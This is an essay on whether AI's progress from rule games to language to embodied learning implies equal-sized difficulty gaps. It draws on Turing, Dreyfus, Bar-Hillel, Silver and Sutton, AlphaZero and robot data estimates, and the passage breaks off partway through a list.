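# Rule games, language and embodied experience as stages of difficulty for AI, and whether the gaps between them are comparable

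## The argument that machines face three stages of difficulty

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often rank tasks by how hard they are for machines, and a common ranking has three levels. Games such as chess, which computers have long played better than any human, are the easiest. Language is harder, and computers handled it badly until large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Learning from experience in the physical world, as a child learns to pour water or climb stairs, is the hardest. Some forecasters who accept this ranking argue that because more computing power, data and money took machines from games to language, more of the same will take them from language to the physical world.

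The argument's three stages of difficulty are rule games, language and embodied experiential learning. A rule game, such as chess, Go or backgammon, has fully stated rules, a definite end and a clear result. Experiential learning means learning from the results of one's own actions instead of from human examples. An embodied system acts through a physical body with sensors and motors. These two properties are separate, since a program can learn a video game by playing it without having a body, and a factory robot can repeat a fixed routine without learning anything. A gap is the difference in difficulty between two stages. Measuring it requires a unit, which might be years of research, quantity of data, or FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system.

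### The steps of the argument

1. Machines master rule games first, language second and embodied experiential learning last.
2. Each stage adds a difficulty that the stage before it lacked.
3. More computing power, data and money closed the gap between rule games and language.
4. Therefore more computing power, data and money will close the gap between language and embodied experiential learning, at a similar cost. This is the disputed step.

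The added difficulties in step 2 are fairly concrete. A programmer can write down the rules of chess, and the final position shows who won. A chess program can therefore generate its own training data through self-play, and it has a perfect verifier, meaning a procedure that checks quickly and reliably whether an answer or action was right. Language has no complete rulebook or final score, but it has a huge written record that a model can learn to imitate. Nobody has kept a comparable record of the forces and movements involved in handling objects. A machine that has to learn these by acting may also wait a long time for the result of each attempt, and may break something while trying.

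Step 3 is more contestable than it looks. Its defenders can point to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data or computation. But language models did not come from enlarging chess programs. Researchers developed new methods in between, and a count of computing power and money leaves those methods out unless one treats them as something the money bought.

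The first three steps can all be true and the fourth still false, because step 1 is only an ordinal ranking, which gives the order of items but not the distances between them. Several of the writers who supplied parts of this argument hold only a weaker conclusion, that some amount of resources will close the remaining gap.

### Games or language first

Turing (1948) ranked games as easier than language for a machine more or less without a body. *Intelligent Machinery*, his report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which remained unpublished until 1968, considered what such a machine could usefully attempt and listed games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He favoured games and cryptography because they need little contact with the outside world; a chess machine only has to tell positions apart and announce its moves. He thought learning a language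 would be the most impressive of the five, since it is the most human, but that it depended too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

Two years later, at the end of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) was less definite about which intellectual fields machines should enter first. He wrote that many people would choose a very abstract activity like chess, but that one could also buy a machine the best sense organs available and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which approach was right and wanted both to be tried. The second fits the three-stage order badly because it puts perception before language. Elsewhere in the paper, he treated the body as dispensable. He thought Helen Keller's education showed that teaching can work as long as teacher and pupil have some way to communicate in both directions.

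The 1950 paper also contains an early design for experiential learning. Turing described a "child machine" in which a punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur and a reward signal makes them more likely. He had built one and taught it a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success. He also saw that if a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of those signals. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take a great many blows. A machine that can take orders in some language needs far fewer signals to learn from experience, which is at least one reason to expect language to come before experience.

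Turing considered the machines of 1950 fast enough and thought the main shortage was of programs. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day and estimated that, at that rate, sixty people might write what was needed in fifty years if they threw nothing away.

Chess became a central project of early AI research. Computer scientists have called it the "drosophila" of AI since the mid-1960s, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) explains that they seem to mean chess is a simple, familiar system that researchers can use to learn about more complex ones. The comparison holds only if what they learn from chess also applies to those systems.

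Early chess programs worked by symbol manipulation, applying explicit rules to discrete symbols. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, held that any physical symbol system "of sufficient size" could become generally intelligent with further organisation. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, quotes and criticises this claim. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A year later he, Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would enable machines to prove an important theorem and compose serious music. They based this on their experience with logic and chess, so it is an early example of estimating the difficulty of the next step from that of the last.

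The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus rejected the assumption behind this inference. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, his 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, reported that the three men's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960. Dreyfus blamed the optimism partly on a belief that intelligent activities differ only in their degree of complexity. He argued that there were four types of intelligent activity, that programmers could handle two of them, and that significant progress on the others would require an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the human brain. If he was right, more resources of the existing kind would never close the gap. Later developments have only partly supported him. Machines now translate and converse on digital hardware, so he overestimated the need for a new kind of computer, but they do it with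 trained neural networks rather than the explicit rules he was criticising.

William Benzon restates the contrast between games and language in *Chess, Language, and AI @3QD* (2026), a post introducing his essay on chess and language as paradigm cases for AI. He points out that work on the two began in separate disciplines. AI researchers studied chess from the start but turned to natural language only in the 1970s, while computational linguists worked on machine translation. He considers chess bounded and language unbounded. Chess has six kinds of piece, all with sharply defined moves, on a board of 64 squares. If words are the pieces of language, there are tens or hundreds of thousands of them, their proper use is not sharply defined, and the board is the whole world.

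Benzon's contrast gives good support for putting games before language, but less for separating language from the physical world, because he also holds that the domain of language is inseparable from embodied experience. Models without bodies have learned fluent English from text, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. They may well rely on the embodied experience of the people who wrote the text, but then a machine can get far into the second stage before it needs any such experience of its own.

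All three levels appear together in Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI. People naively think chess harder than language and language harder than muscle control, he writes, and the truth is "the exact opposite". By "the truth" he means difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, while software took until the 2010s to match people at picking out the cats in a photograph. (The paradox of his title is the observation that adult reasoning tasks came more easily to computers than a small child's perception and movement.)

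Erdil thinks people get the order wrong because they judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed the median person. Mathematics looks hard because one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Abilities that barely vary between people look easy, no matter how much machinery they require.

His third item, muscle control, is a skill rather than a way of learning, though, and a robot could in principle acquire it by copying human demonstrations. He also doesn't infer that the next step will take similar resources. He expects better data and algorithms to be enough for machines to master tasks that resemble language, but he expects work that demands dexterity, such as plumbing or surgery, to take longer to automate.

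### Simulation, human data, experience

The sequence that ends with learning from experience comes from David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner. Both specialize in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain a reward. Their 2025 preprint of a book chapter, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divides recent AI into three eras.

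In the era of simulation, programs learned inside simulators with a clear reward, and they reached or passed human level at backgammon, Go, chess, poker and several video games. But they never moved from closed problems with one precisely defined reward to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined rewards. In the era of human data, systems got around this obstacle by training on human text, which contains examples of a very wide range of tasks. This gave them breadth, but Silver and Sutton argue that a system that imitates people has trouble discovering what people do not know, and that high-quality human data is running out. In the era of experience, which they consider imminent, agents will generate most of their data by acting.

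These eras do not quite match the three stages. Their chart is a sketch of which methods dominated when, and its vertical axis seems to represent the share of the field's effort and computation that went into reinforcement learning, not how hard the work was. Besides rule games, the first era includes a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube and a system for cooling data centres. Self-play is a form of learning from experience, so that method is, if anything, the oldest. Using it outside a simulator, where nobody has defined the reward in advance, would be new.

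Three of the four features Silver and Sutton give for an experiential agent concern its experience, its environment and its rewards. Its experience continues for months or years, whereas most language models have short exchanges and carry little over from one to the next. It acts in and observes an environment by running code, operating a computer or reading sensors, rather than only exchanging text with a user. Its rewards are also grounded, meaning that they come from the consequences of an action rather than an expert's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a person who reports whether a cake tasted good supplies a grounded reward, while an expert who grades the recipe before it is baked does not.

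The fourth mark is planning and reasoning from experience. The agent may build a world model that predicts the results of its actions, and correct the model against what actually happens. Silver and Sutton argue for this from history. An agent that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one from 300 years ago by Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these explanations by making predictions and running experiments. An agent that only imitates human reasoning would inherit its errors and have no way to discover them.

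Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking program, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is an impressive case of experience overtaking human data, but it is also about as close to a rule game as mathematics gets, since the proof checker is a perfect verifier. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes generalisation, especially to problems with no clear right or wrong answer, as perhaps the biggest challenge for reinforcement learning.

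Silver and Sutton are optimistic. They believe that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation, but they don't estimate the resources needed. This supports only the weaker conclusion that the gap will close, and leaves open whether closing it will take resources similar to those needed to reach language.

### Experience with and without a body

None of the four marks requires a body. An agent that writes code, runs it and learns from the errors could have all of them. Silver still describes the next advance broadly. According to the newsletter essay *The Shape of the Ask*, he included simulated experience along with action and trial and error in an April 2026 WIRED interview. So "learning from experience" can mean learning in any environment, including digital ones, or only learning with a body.

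On the wide reading, machines are already some way into the third stage. *Learn2Play Bench*, a benchmark published in October 2026, had language-model agents and college students play games whose rules they had to discover, with 21 to 30 students per game. In the main experiments, the best student reached a higher maximum score than the models, though not in every game against every agent. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best student in two games and lost in two others. How the two groups used what they had learned may be more interesting. In the games with fixed layouts or rules, agents repeated themselves more, with an average similarity between successive action sequences of 0.66, against 0.54 for the top human players. After a worse round, those players set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, and agents did so 22% of the time. Because these comparisons use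 only the strongest few students from a small group, they hold the agents to a demanding standard and are a poor guide to how a typical student played.

Unlike rule games, the games on this benchmark don't state their rules, but they still have a score. Ordinary digital work often has neither. *Echo* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from use in digital workspaces, identifies the lack of an "automatic oracle" as the fundamental challenge. The agent accumulates plenty of experience, but no program can check whether its changes served the real purpose of the task. Silver and Sutton would reply that there are many usable signals, such as costs, error rates, exam results and heart rates, and that a reward function could learn from a user's feedback which of them to combine. That is plausible, but it again depends on human judgement, and a signal that is easy to measure may still be the wrong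 one.

The narrow reading adds the difficulty that physical trials take time. In a digital environment, more computing power yields more experience fairly directly, because one can run more copies at once. A robot gathers experience only as fast as physical events happen, and so does a bodiless agent that has to wait for the result of a drug trial. Silver and Sutton concede that this delay may naturally slow progress. A good enough simulator would reduce the delay, but reinforcement learning has already had trouble transferring what is learned in simulation to reality.

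The four-step argument is about the narrow reading. Agents that get better at unfamiliar computer games are evidence for it only to the extent that what they learn, or how they learn it, carries over to machines with bodies.

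## What it would mean for two gaps to be the same size

The disputed step of the argument is the prediction that closing the gap between language and embodied experiential learning will take about the same resources as closing the gap between rule games and language. Comparing the two requires a unit of measurement, which a ranking of the three stages doesn't provide.

A forecaster can't infer the ratio of the gaps between the stages from their order of difficulty alone. Difficulty scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as 1, 2 and 300, or 1, 299 and 300. Any scores that keep the stages in order represent the ranking equally well. For any positive number r, one can score the stages 0, 1 and 1 + r, which makes the upper gap r times the lower one.

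Comparing the sizes of two gaps requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, such as degrees Celsius. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit because the conversion multiplies every difference by the same number. Difficulty for machines has no agreed scale of this kind, only several quantities that tend to increase with difficulty.

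### Equal in one unit, unequal in another

Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 10^20 FLOP to train a system that masters rule games, 10^24 for language and 10^28 for embodied experiential learning. Each stage takes 10,000 times as much computation as the one before, so the two gaps are equal in orders of magnitude (powers of ten). But the difference in FLOP between language and embodied learning is 10,000 times the difference between games and language.

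The gaps can also be measured in dollars or years. Suppose the three systems cost $1,000, $1 million and $1 billion to train, and the price of a FLOP falls tenfold between each system and the next. Each gap is then a thousandfold increase in cost and a 10,000-fold increase in compute. If the largest training runs grow tenfold a year until machines master language, and tenfold every three years after that, the first gap takes four years to cross and the second takes twelve.

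| Unit | Games to language | Language to embodied learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders of magnitude of FLOP | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Years | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Dollars | about 1 million | about 1 billion | about 1,000 |
| FLOP | about 10^24 | about 10^28 | 10,000 |

All four rows describe the same three systems, but the claim of a similar cost is true only in the top row. "Cost" most naturally suggests dollars, and in dollars the claim is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A defender of the argument can say they meant the top row, i.e. that multiplying resources by the same factor again will be enough. That claim is coherent, but it needs a separate argument that anyone will be able to pay, since an organisation that could find a million dollars may not be able to find a billion.

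### What each unit would tell a forecaster

Most people want forecasts in calendar years, but these are hard to extrapolate because the amount of work done in a year varies. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1959) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. He put the whole field that year at the equivalent of about three full-time researchers and $10,000. For 1958 he estimated 200 to 250 researchers and $3 million, or roughly 70 to 80 times the labour and 300 times the money. A forecaster who treated those two years as equal steps towards translation would badly misjudge the effort involved, though these figures don't measure what the effort achieved.

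Computation is easier to project. Forecasters can estimate how much a training run used and when somebody will be able to afford a run of a given size. But the FLOP count for the final run excludes failed experiments and the work of the people who designed the method. Forecasters can account for better algorithms by converting them into "effective" computation, where an algorithm that does the same job with a tenth of the arithmetic counts as a tenfold increase in FLOP. This conversion doesn't work for an algorithm that does something its predecessors couldn't have done with any finite amount of computation.

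A machine can also be held back by a lack of data to learn from, but data is a poor unit for comparing the stages because each uses a different kind. Nobody knows how many words of text are equivalent to an hour of pouring water. Data and computation are nearly the same unit only in rule games, where a program can use computation to generate its own data through self-play.

Measuring a gap in money combines the costs of chips, salaries and data, and lets a forecaster judge whether the next attempt is affordable. But people can spend a lot on a problem without getting much closer to solving it. Dreyfus reported in 1965 that five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years since researchers built the first mechanical dictionary, a program that looks up and replaces words one at a time. He considered machine translation AI's most expensive research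 and its most unequivocal failure.

The number of missing ideas would be the most useful thing to know if the critics are right, but it is also the hardest to measure. People could reasonably disagree about whether the path from chess programs to language models took two important ideas or twenty, and nobody can count the ideas researchers haven't had yet. One can estimate the average wait for a new paradigm from past cases, but only after deciding which cases qualify. If a gap consists mainly of one missing idea, more computing power helps by making experiments cheaper, but there is no reason to expect the idea to arrive as predictably as new chips do.

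### The first-step fallacy

The objection that early progress doesn't show how much work remains is nearly as old as AI. Dreyfus quotes Bar-Hillel's explanation of why early machine translation researchers felt that a working system was close. They had solved many problems fairly readily, but these were the simplest ones. The supposedly few that remained were very hard, and the gap between the programs' output and good translation was "still enormous".

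This passage also gives a reason for the error. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the problems they have already solved are a biased sample, and their speed on those will usually overstate their speed on the rest. This bias doesn't prove that every later gap is larger than every earlier one, because solving easy problems can produce tools that make hard ones easier. But a forecaster who assumes equal gaps is making a substantive assumption, and probably one that is too optimistic.

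In *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) drew a stronger conclusion from his experience, that such translation was not feasible. He complained that many researchers were reluctant to give up their "pet idea" of translation with no human involved, and he thought this was one reason why nobody was even planning centres that would automate parts of the work and save translators' time. His conclusion seems right as advice for the 1960s, but it has aged badly as a claim about what machines could ever do. It also goes well beyond his better point about the gap, that an early success doesn't show the goal is near, which leaves open whether the goal can be reached.

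*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) credits Bar-Hillel with naming the "first-step fallacy" and quotes Dreyfus's definition of it. The fallacy is the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum since its first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress towards the end of that continuum. His brother, the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon.

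One of Dreyfus's examples was a prediction by the computer scientist Herbert Gelernter. In 1959 Gelernter had a program that proved theorems of school geometry, and a year later he wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called this the first prediction short-range enough to have been completely discredited by the time he wrote. Another example was chess. In the nine years after a Los Alamos program beat a weak player on a six-by-six board, Dreyfus wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played poorly on a full-sized board.

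### Dreyfus's classes of task

Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause, which was that researchers took success with one class of task as evidence about another. His four classes were:

- Associationistic tasks, in which meaning and context don't matter, such as memorising nonsense syllables or translating word by word from a dictionary.
- Simple formal tasks, which have explicit rules and are small enough to calculate, such as tic-tac-toe, elementary logic and, a little awkwardly, checkers.
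- Complex formal tasks, which also have explicit rules but far too many possibilities to list, such as chess and Go.
- Nonformal tasks, which depend on a context that nobody has spelled out, such as solving riddles, recognising distorted patterns and using a natural language.

He thought digital computers could make only a little progress on complex formal tasks and none on nonformal ones. The list above runs from most to least tractable, but his 1965 table put nonformal tasks immediately after associationistic ones. He later moved them to the end, but warned that even this order was too encouraging because it made them look like one more level on a single scale of complexity. He considered them a different kind of thing, and more primitive than formal reasoning.

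The line between simple and complex formal tasks is the easiest to check. Dreyfus accepted that they differ in degree but argued that exponential growth turned this into a difference in kind. If a player has about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means considering 810,000 sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means considering about 656 billion. Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* reprints a 1968 reply by the MIT researcher Seymour Papert. Papert found "nothing but muddle" in Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess, and accused Dreyfus of treating his own failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as evidence that no algorithm would. Papert was right about chess, where the barrier turned out to be a matter of degree. Machines passed the best human players through faster computers and better ways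 of discarding bad moves, although Go also required neural networks.

Dreyfus's nonformal class makes it harder to use his work against the three-stage argument today. He put all our everyday activities in indeterminate situations into this class and gave the use of natural language as the most striking example. His main boundary therefore lies between games and language, not between language and ordinary life, and machines have since crossed it. Crossing it doesn't mean that the hard part is over, because the class is defined by what 1960s programs lacked, and tasks that defeat one kind of program for the same reason may differ greatly in what they require of another.

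Dreyfus also quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggesting that pattern recognition and translation might need a computer whose individual components don't perform simple, easily described functions. This describes a neural network fairly well, and a forecaster in 1965 could not have learned from counting FLOP that the methods for training a good one were missing.

### Continuous or not, and on how many dimensions

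The New York Review of Books, reviewing one of Dreyfus's books, said he was attacking the principle that "moving from simple to complex is just moving from less to more". Mitchell lists a similar belief as the first of her four fallacies, "Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence". She writes that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume the field is that much further along toward general AI. Her examples include descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution and of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a step toward general intelligence.

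Deep Blue's methods led to better chess and not much else, but since she wrote, enlarging and further training models of GPT-3's type has produced systems that handle many tasks GPT-3 could not. So calling something a first step can be right, but it's a mistake to infer this from how impressive the result looks. It's better to ask whether the same method keeps improving on tasks that its developers didn't design it for.

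Whether abilities form a continuum and how many dimensions they vary along are separate questions, though writers on this subject tend to confuse them. The continuum that Dreyfus rejected in 1965 was already multi-dimensional. Adding dimensions would not have satisfied him, because he objected to the assumption that there were no breaks. One could also accept that every ability comes in degrees but deny that the degrees add up to a single quantity.

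Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) take this second position in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of both. There are a great many goals and environments, and a system can be excellent with some and hopeless with others. To get a single number, one would have to divide the whole range into types of task, decide how much each type matters, score the system on each and combine the scores. Every step involves arbitrary choices. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, an equally plausible Model Y will always give it a very different number.

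They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman abilities with elementary failures in ways that people rarely do. One bizarre mistake therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for an optical illusion doesn't show that humans lack it. Nor is a high IQ score evidence of broad ability. They also note that claims of exponential growth in intelligence depend on being able to order intelligences, since otherwise there is nothing to plot.

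This is a stronger objection than the one about ordinal rankings, because it casts doubt on the ranking itself. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are criticising a ranking of systems by intelligence, but their objection also applies to the three-stage argument's ranking of tasks by difficulty, because each stage is a bundle of tasks. Dreyfus dates the first mechanical dictionary to 1954 and describes the Los Alamos chess program as a success of 1956, so machines could do one small part of language before they could play even bad chess. Whether language came "after" games depends on which tasks one counts and how well a machine must do them to have mastered them.

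Some orderings hold under any reasonable choice of weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric. The sizes of the gaps depend much more on the weights. Suppose three systems are scored out of ten for handling words and for handling objects. System A gets 1 and 1, system B gets 9 and 2, and system C gets 10 and 10. Since C beats B on both abilities and B beats A on both, every weighting gives the order A, B, C. If words carry 90% of the weight, the gap from B to C is about a quarter of the gap from A to B. If objects carry 90%, it is more than four times as large. A forecaster could be right about the order and still get very different answers about the gaps by changing the weights.

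### The number of stages is a choice

AI's progress can be divided into stages other than rule games, language and embodied experience. In a talk on the increasing role in AI of sensorimotor experience (what an agent senses and does), Sutton counts four steps. First, researchers came to see AI as designing agents that sense and act. Second, they came to define an agent's goal by a reward signal. Third, they have begun to represent the agent's situation by summarising its past experience instead of describing the world from outside. Fourth, they have begun to express its knowledge as predictions of future experience. Sutton regards the first two steps as mostly complete and the last two as in progress or still to come. Language isn't one of the steps, so someone who started from his list would have no reason to ask whether the gap after language resembles the gap before it.

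The choice of stages affects forecasts even when everyone agrees about the history. In the invented figures used earlier, rule games took 10^20 FLOP and language took 10^24. A forecaster who assumes that every gap spans the same number of orders of magnitude would expect embodied learning at 10^28. If the forecaster adds a stage after language, in which machines learn to use unfamiliar software by trial and error, that stage falls at 10^28 and embodied learning moves to 10^32. Adding a stage to the list therefore multiplies the computation expected for embodied learning by 10,000, without any new evidence about machines.

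### Whether one unit is enough

A forecaster can answer most of this by dropping the claim to measure intelligence. Predicting dates only requires a quantity reliably related to them. Age predicts when children lose their milk teeth, though it doesn't measure teeth. Similarly, the logarithm of training computation might predict when machines acquire an ability, even if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that no number captures how intelligent machines are.

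The logarithm is a sensible candidate because, when computation grows by a constant factor each year, equal distances in orders of magnitude take equal amounts of time. The prediction is simple:

years remaining = orders of magnitude still needed ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

If a task needs 10^28 FLOP, today's largest runs use 10^24, and that figure grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the wait is eight years. If the forecaster knows only that the task needs between 10^26 and 10^34 FLOP, the wait is between four and twenty years. The growth rate also depends on spending, so the forecaster still has to look at the dollar row of the table.

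The difficulty now lies in estimating one number, the computation that the new task requires. If the forecaster gets it by assuming that the next gap equals the last, the formula still depends on the disputed step and only adds arithmetic. If the number comes from somewhere else, such as measurements of how robots improve with more training, the forecast no longer depends on the comparison with games and language. The reply is a good defence of forecasting with computation, but it doesn't justify the inference from one gap to another.

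A record of successful predictions across many gaps would make the comparison credible. Two gaps are far too few, especially as only one has closed, and a single case can't show how much gaps vary. Researchers would need to estimate in advance how much computation each task on a long list requires. The tasks would have to be specific, such as pouring water in an unfamiliar kitchen and managing not to spill any in nine attempts out of ten. The estimates would have to hold for developers who use different methods, and for physical tasks as well as digital ones.

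Forecasts based on log computation would also have to be more accurate than forecasts based on the date alone. Over a period when computation grows steadily, anything that improves with time will appear to improve with log computation, including progress that really came from new ideas or better data. The informative cases are those in which computation did not track the date, such as a well-funded field that had the computation early, or a laboratory that reached the same result years later with the same amount. If abilities arrive when the computation does, whatever the year, log computation is a sound basis for forecasting. But if machines repeatedly have enough computation and still fail until somebody finds a new method, the gap in computation is the wrong one to measure.

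## Arguments from the structure of the tasks

A forecaster can look at what a learner has to work with at each stage instead of extrapolating from the last gap. It helps to have a simulator that shows the results of an action before anyone takes it, a record of how people have done the task, and feedback on whether each attempt worked.

A rule game has an exact simulator and exact feedback. Language mainly offers a large supply of recorded examples, while physical action has few recorded examples and no exact simulator. On this account, the stages get harder because the learner loses resources it could rely on earlier, and some of these losses can be roughly measured.

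### How AlphaZero learned chess

DeepMind's program AlphaZero shows how much a learner can do with a perfect simulator. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone, without seeing any human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, describe a loop with these steps:

1. A neural network, which starts with random settings, takes in a board position. It produces a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate of the final result, v.
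2. Before each move, the program simulates hundreds of continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that it has rarely tried. The rules supply the position after every imagined move.
3. The program counts how often its simulations began with each move and turns the counts into probabilities, π. These are usually a better guide than p because they include some looking ahead. The program then picks a move at random, with the odds given by π.
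4. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. Training adjusts the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.
6. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The quantity that training reduces in the fifth step is

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a bad forecast of the result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the term equals (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. With an estimate of −0.9, it would have been only 0.01. The second term penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search. The third keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large, and the constant c sets its weight. The loop works because searching improves on the network's first guesses, and better first guesses improve the next search.

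The rules generate the imagined positions, determine when a game is over and score it, so no human grader is needed.

The 2017 preprint on AlphaZero, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, lists 44 million training games of chess, played in nine hours with 800 simulations per move. That is about 1,400 games a second, spread over 5,000 specialised chips. The 2018 paper kept the chess and shogi figures but raised the count for Go from 21 million games to 140 million, as Hiroshi Yamashita noted in a mailing-list post, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

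### The same number of attempts with a robot

Suppose a robot practises putting a glass on a shelf, and each attempt takes 30 seconds. If it never stops, it makes about 1.05 million attempts a year. Matching AlphaZero's 44 million games would take it about 42 years. A thousand robots could do it in about 15 days.

A company that could afford the robots could make 44 million attempts in just fifteen days, but AlphaZero had several advantages besides the number of games it played. The biggest was probably its simulated play. If a game lasts 100 moves, counting both players', then 800 simulations per move come to 80,000 per game and about 3.5 trillion altogether. A robot can't try 800 ways of gripping a glass and then undo their effects. It also has to reset the scene between attempts, and a 30-second reset would double the total time. AlphaZero began by playing at random, and its mistakes did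 no damage, but a robot can break things. If it did so once in every 10,000 attempts, 44 million attempts would mean 4,400 breakages.

The calculation also covers only one task. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, even though chess always starts from the same position. Household tasks are less uniform because glasses, shelves and kitchens vary. If a household robot needed 1,000 skills and practising one never helped with another, learning them all would take about 42,000 robot-years, or 42 years for a thousand robots.

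In other respects, the comparison overstates the difficulty for robots. Their skills overlap, and they can begin by copying people, while AlphaZero had no human games to learn from. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training, but it overtook Stockfish less than halfway through.

At least one fleet of physical robots has made more attempts at its task than AlphaZero played games of chess. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg writes that machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, sorted over 100 million packages in four years and recorded 22 years of data. If those 22 years are all working time, the machines sorted a package about every seven seconds, and they still drop one a few times an hour. Ambi combines learned models with conventional engineering, so the machines didn't learn from scratch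 by trial and error, and this isn't a test of AlphaZero's method. But it does suggest that repeating one task a very large number of times makes a machine good at that task and perhaps at similar ones (Ambi's next product stacks packages), and that varied experience is scarcer than repeated experience.

### Text in place of a simulator

A conversation has no winner, so a language model can't get feedback by talking to itself and checking the result. It can get a substitute from written text. During training, the model predicts the next word of a text and compares its prediction with the word that actually follows. A trillion words provide roughly a trillion such checks, and no person has to do the checking. Each check is fast and exact, but it only measures agreement with what somebody wrote, which may be false or foolish. Language models got a long way because there was so much of this feedback,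 even though it is weaker than the feedback chess programs get.

Yann LeCun, a neural network researcher who shared the 2018 Turing Award, thinks the text used to train a large language model is small compared with what a child takes in. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) quotes his arithmetic from a podcast. A model trains on about 10^13 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At two bytes each, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and in that time about 10^15 bytes have reached the visual cortex, 50 times as much data as the model's text. LeCun concludes that people learn most of what they know by observing and interacting with the world.

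But raw byte counts don't measure useful information. LeCun's figures imply that a child's eyes deliver about 17 million bytes a second, while the reader in his comparison takes in about 11 bytes a second. Most of that visual data nearly repeats what arrived a moment before. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives about 60 billion bytes and learns very little from them. If 98% of the visual data is redundant, the child's lead over the language model disappears. Children born blind receive almost no visual data and still learn to talk and to handle objects. Text is much denser, since people usually write down what they consider worth saying.

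LeCun could still be right that language leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, but his byte count isn't good evidence for it.

### The missing record of physical skill

Goldberg measures data in time instead of bytes. He estimates that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The "100,000-year data gap" is the difference between that figure and the largest robot dataset reported when he wrote, which contained about one year of data.

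How scarce robot data appears depends heavily on the unit of measurement. A year of continuous video at the rate LeCun assumes for a child's eyes comes to about 5.5 × 10^14 bytes, or 27 times all the text in his example, so robot data that is extremely scarce in Goldberg's unit could be plentiful in LeCun's. Goldberg's unit is the better guide for robotics because he counts only recordings that combine video with the robot's motion commands, which a robot has to learn to produce.

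Goldberg says that at current rates of collection, a general-purpose robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be 100,000 years away, but those rates could rise. If robots record one year of data in the first year and the amount recorded each year doubles after that, the total passes 100,000 years in the seventeenth year. With tenfold annual growth, it does so in the sixth. No one has shown that robots need as many hours of data as chatbots do, either. LeCun's four-year-old has been awake for less than two years, though the child may also have inherited a great deal from evolution.

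The harder question is where more data would come from. Goldberg considers several sources:

- People can steer robots through a task by remote control. This records every joint position exactly, but the work is slow and takes skill.
- YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, many thousands of times what a four-year-old has seen. But software can't recover the three-dimensional motion of fingers and objects from it precisely enough.
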